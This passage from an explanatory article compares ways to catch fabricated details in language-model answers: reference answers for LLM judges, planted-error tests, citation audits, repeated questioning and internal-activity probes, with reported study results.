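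Neither repair covers every false connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

### Comparing with a reference answer

If someone has established the right answer, an evaluator can compare each response with it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps models that judge answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts, and provided worked answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and had six models answer all 200. Human experts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, a much stricter rule than FActScore's average.

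Five of the models also acted as judges. They worked without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human's. The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows how well two of the judges picked the correct answer from a pair.

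| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, the model judges did well only on questions they could answer themselves. A human reference made them nearly as accurate on the questions they couldn't answer. With one, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, matched or beat GPT-4o without one. Using a judge's own answer as the reference made its judgments worse when that answer was wrong.

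*Competence, Not Accuracy* offers a simple explanation: a judge without a reference has to solve the question itself and see whether the answers match. The 2026 paper assumes $k$ possible answers and a judge that finds the right one with probability $c$, with its errors spread evenly over the others. It would then accept right and wrong answers at these rates:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = c, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

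If a question has four possible answers and the judge has a 70% chance of solving it, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If its chance of solving the question is 25%, it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, which makes it useless.

Fabrications can break the assumption that errors are evenly spread. A judge that can't identify who wrote the paper on human estimates may make the same guess as the chatbot. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, it would name Tversky first 40% of the time and Yaniv 25% of the time. It would then accept Tversky, the false author, more often than Yaniv, the true one, and do worse than random guessing.

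In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and also found that, without a reference, they tended to credit wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their decisions, depending on the setting, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments. That maximum shows that some verdicts had depended little on the right answer before the judge had it.

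Language-model judges make mistakes even when they have the answer key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small open-weight judges graded 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, of which 20.4% were correct.

| Judge, with the answer key | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy it reported | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
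| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 10.3% | 25.2% | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.7% | 17.0% | 32.5% | 2.4 | −0.25 |

The values of $d'$ and $c$ are estimates from the acceptance rates. The smaller judge separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the larger judge, but it was more lenient. Because most answers were wrong, its leniency made the systems it graded look more than 1.5 times as accurate as they were. Without the answer key, neither judge could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

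The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues edited human-written references so that they gave a wrong final answer in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with experts was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the false ones. This matters in practice because developers often have a model write the references. The researchers examined 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test, and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15. References from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human ones (0.61) once people had verified them.

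A judge may also disregard a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that replacing the correct name in a reference with a false one made judges' scores unreliable. Ramprasad and Wallace found a milder effect in GPT-4o-mini, which rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with common knowledge and in 3.1% when the source contradicted common knowledge. This tendency protects a judge from some false references but also leads it to reject new or surprising facts.

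Reference answers work best when a question has only one acceptable answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges on 500 pairs of answers using balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers. Balanced accuracy was 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with relevant background knowledge and 91.9% with the reference answer. Part of the gain from the reference was automatic, because the correct answers repeated it. For summaries, which can be good in many different ways, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

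*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders given only a reference answer can also reject answers that are correct but less specific. If the reference for the painter's birth date is "9 November 1961", a strict judge may mark both "14 March 1962" and "the early 1960s" wrong.

### Planting errors to test the evaluator

A developer can test an evaluator by adding known errors to correct answers and checking whether the scores fall. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 questions from Google users. For each question, a model paraphrased the correct answer and then wrote four versions, each with more false details than the last. The researchers scored the 500 texts with judge models and with programs that split text into claims, such as RAGAS. The RAGAS score combines the share of the answer's claims that a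 reference supports with the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers.

A perfect result would be a correlation of −1 between version number and score, meaning the score falls by the same amount at each step. RAGAS, using GPT-4o-mini, reached −0.87. Six judge models, which also had the reference, ranged from −0.62 to −0.74. The two groups mostly used different models, but Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both. It reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it split the text into claims for a separate checking program. Claim-splitting therefore seems better at tracking how many details are false.

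That is different from finding out whether an answer is right. One test question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The first altered version of the answer moves the Declaration of Independence to 5 August 1776, and the next two add further errors, but all three still correctly state that the colonies were "no longer under British rule". Only the last version changes this to Spanish rule.

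An evaluator that graded only the answer to the user's question would give full marks to the first four texts and zero to the fifth. If every question followed this pattern, its correlation would be −0.71, about the same as the judges'. A lower score on this test could therefore mean that a judge is insensitive to errors, or that it sensibly gives less weight to minor ones. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that their changes can miss the core fact in a long answer. A better test for fabricated detail would alter the central claim and the surrounding details separately.

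### When the citation checker is wrong

Checks on references can be badly wrong, even though references seem easier to check than other claims because software can look them up in a database. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. İlter (2026) withdrew that figure in November. The corrected audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

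The original software read the references from PDF files. Where the PDF had lost a space, the software joined an identifier to the text after it, failed to find the combined string, and counted the citation as invented. It also mistook pieces of tables for citations, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 citations it called phantoms, the new audit automatically matched 652 to the works they cited. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications.

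Even a careful checker can produce mostly false alarms when fabrications are this rare. Suppose it catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of real references. Among 10,000 references with a fabrication rate of 0.14%, it would flag about 13 fabrications and 100 real references, so about one flag in nine would be correct. If half the references were fabricated, as may happen when a chatbot cites papers from memory, 99% of its flags would be correct.

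The corrected audit used both software and a reading of the entries to find the 13 fabrications. Its first automatic pass flagged 49 entries as suspect, including only five of the 13. The other eight counted as partial matches because their titles were close to real ones. İlter calls nine of the 13 "chimeric", meaning they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One gives the correct identifier for the well-known paper "Self-Refine", but with invented authors and extra words in the title. A second automatic pass, which compared authors, flagged only two of the nine, and İlter identified the rest by reading the entries with help from an AI assistant.

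The true rate may be somewhat higher than 0.14%. The first pass accepted a reference if its title matched a real work, and the audit compared authors only for references that failed this pass. The reference in the invented reply has a real title and false authors, so it would have passed as verified. Denny and colleagues searched specifically for references of this type in computing education and found 17. No second person independently checked İlter's verdicts.

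All these checks establish only whether a source exists, and somebody still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

### Asking the model again

An evaluator without a source can question the model that wrote the answer. Agrawal and colleagues proposed this for references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). They asked a model directly whether a paper existed. They also tested this indirectly by asking who wrote the paper, several times in separate conversations. A model that has learned the real record should name the same people each time, but the names are likely to vary if it made the paper up. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent authors for fabricated references and often recalled who wrote the real ones.

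Under the made-up probabilities for the invented reply, the model names Tversky 40% of the time, Yaniv 25% of the time and various others otherwise, so two separate attempts will agree only a little more than 22% of the time (0.40² + 0.25², plus a small amount for the others). If the model knew the author and named him 95% of the time, two attempts would agree at least 90% of the time. A few repetitions would therefore usually distinguish the two cases.

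The model has to choose words with some randomness, because if it always picked the most probable name, it would answer "Tversky" every time. Each question also needs its own conversation, because a model tends to repeat errors it has already written.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error that it makes consistently. If training had linked the paper to Tversky so strongly that the model named him 95% of the time, the false answer would pass this test as easily as a true one. The test measures how consistent the model's answers are, and consistency is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model's consistent answers tend to be right.

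### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can look for uncertainty there without asking more questions. Obeso and colleagues tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had a model with web search label the names, dates and citations in long answers as real or fabricated. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict those labels from the activity of the model that had written the answers. In its simplest form, a probe computes

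$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at one token, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated detail.

For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe ranked a fabricated detail as more suspicious than a genuine one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. This suggests that repeated questioning is of limited use for long answers. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine details would catch about 57% of fabricated ones with the probe and 19% with semantic entropy.

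Probes score each detail where it appears, so they can flag a doubtful name in an otherwise accurate reply. They may also work on models other than the one that produced the training answers, which reduces the amount of labelling needed. But users of commercial chatbots usually can't access the internal activity that probes use, and labels from a web search contain errors.

The invented reply would be a difficult case because its false authors are famous, and a model may recognise a name without having the requested fact. A probe would help only if it responded to uncertainty about who wrote this paper, not just to how familiar the names are. A misconception that the model has learned thoroughly may produce no sign of uncertainty.

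### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the evaluator has available and which errors matter most.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking | A reliable source and a check for every claim | A false central claim among many true details; false connections between true claims |
| Reference answer | A verified answer, prepared in advance | False details that the reference does not cover |
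| Citation lookup | A database, and time to examine doubtful entries | Real sources that do not support the claim; false authors, if the software matches only titles |
| Repeated questioning | Several more answers from the same model | False answers that the model gives consistently |
| Internal probes | Access to the model's activity and labelled examples | Errors that the model has learned as facts |

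A company testing a chatbot on known questions can prepare reference answers. It can then check the central claim of each response against the reference answer and each other claim against a source. Reporting the two results separately would keep accurate details from hiding a wrong answer.

New questions from users have no reference answer. A developer could use probes or repeated questioning to pick out doubtful claims and then look those up, since both methods are quick but unreliable alone. The central claim is worth looking up even if neither method flags it, because both can miss a mistake the model makes confidently.

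A user with time for only one check should also check the central claim. For the invented reply, that means opening the paper or its database record and reading the authors' names. Confirming the journal, volume, issue, year and pages would take longer and would not answer the user's question.
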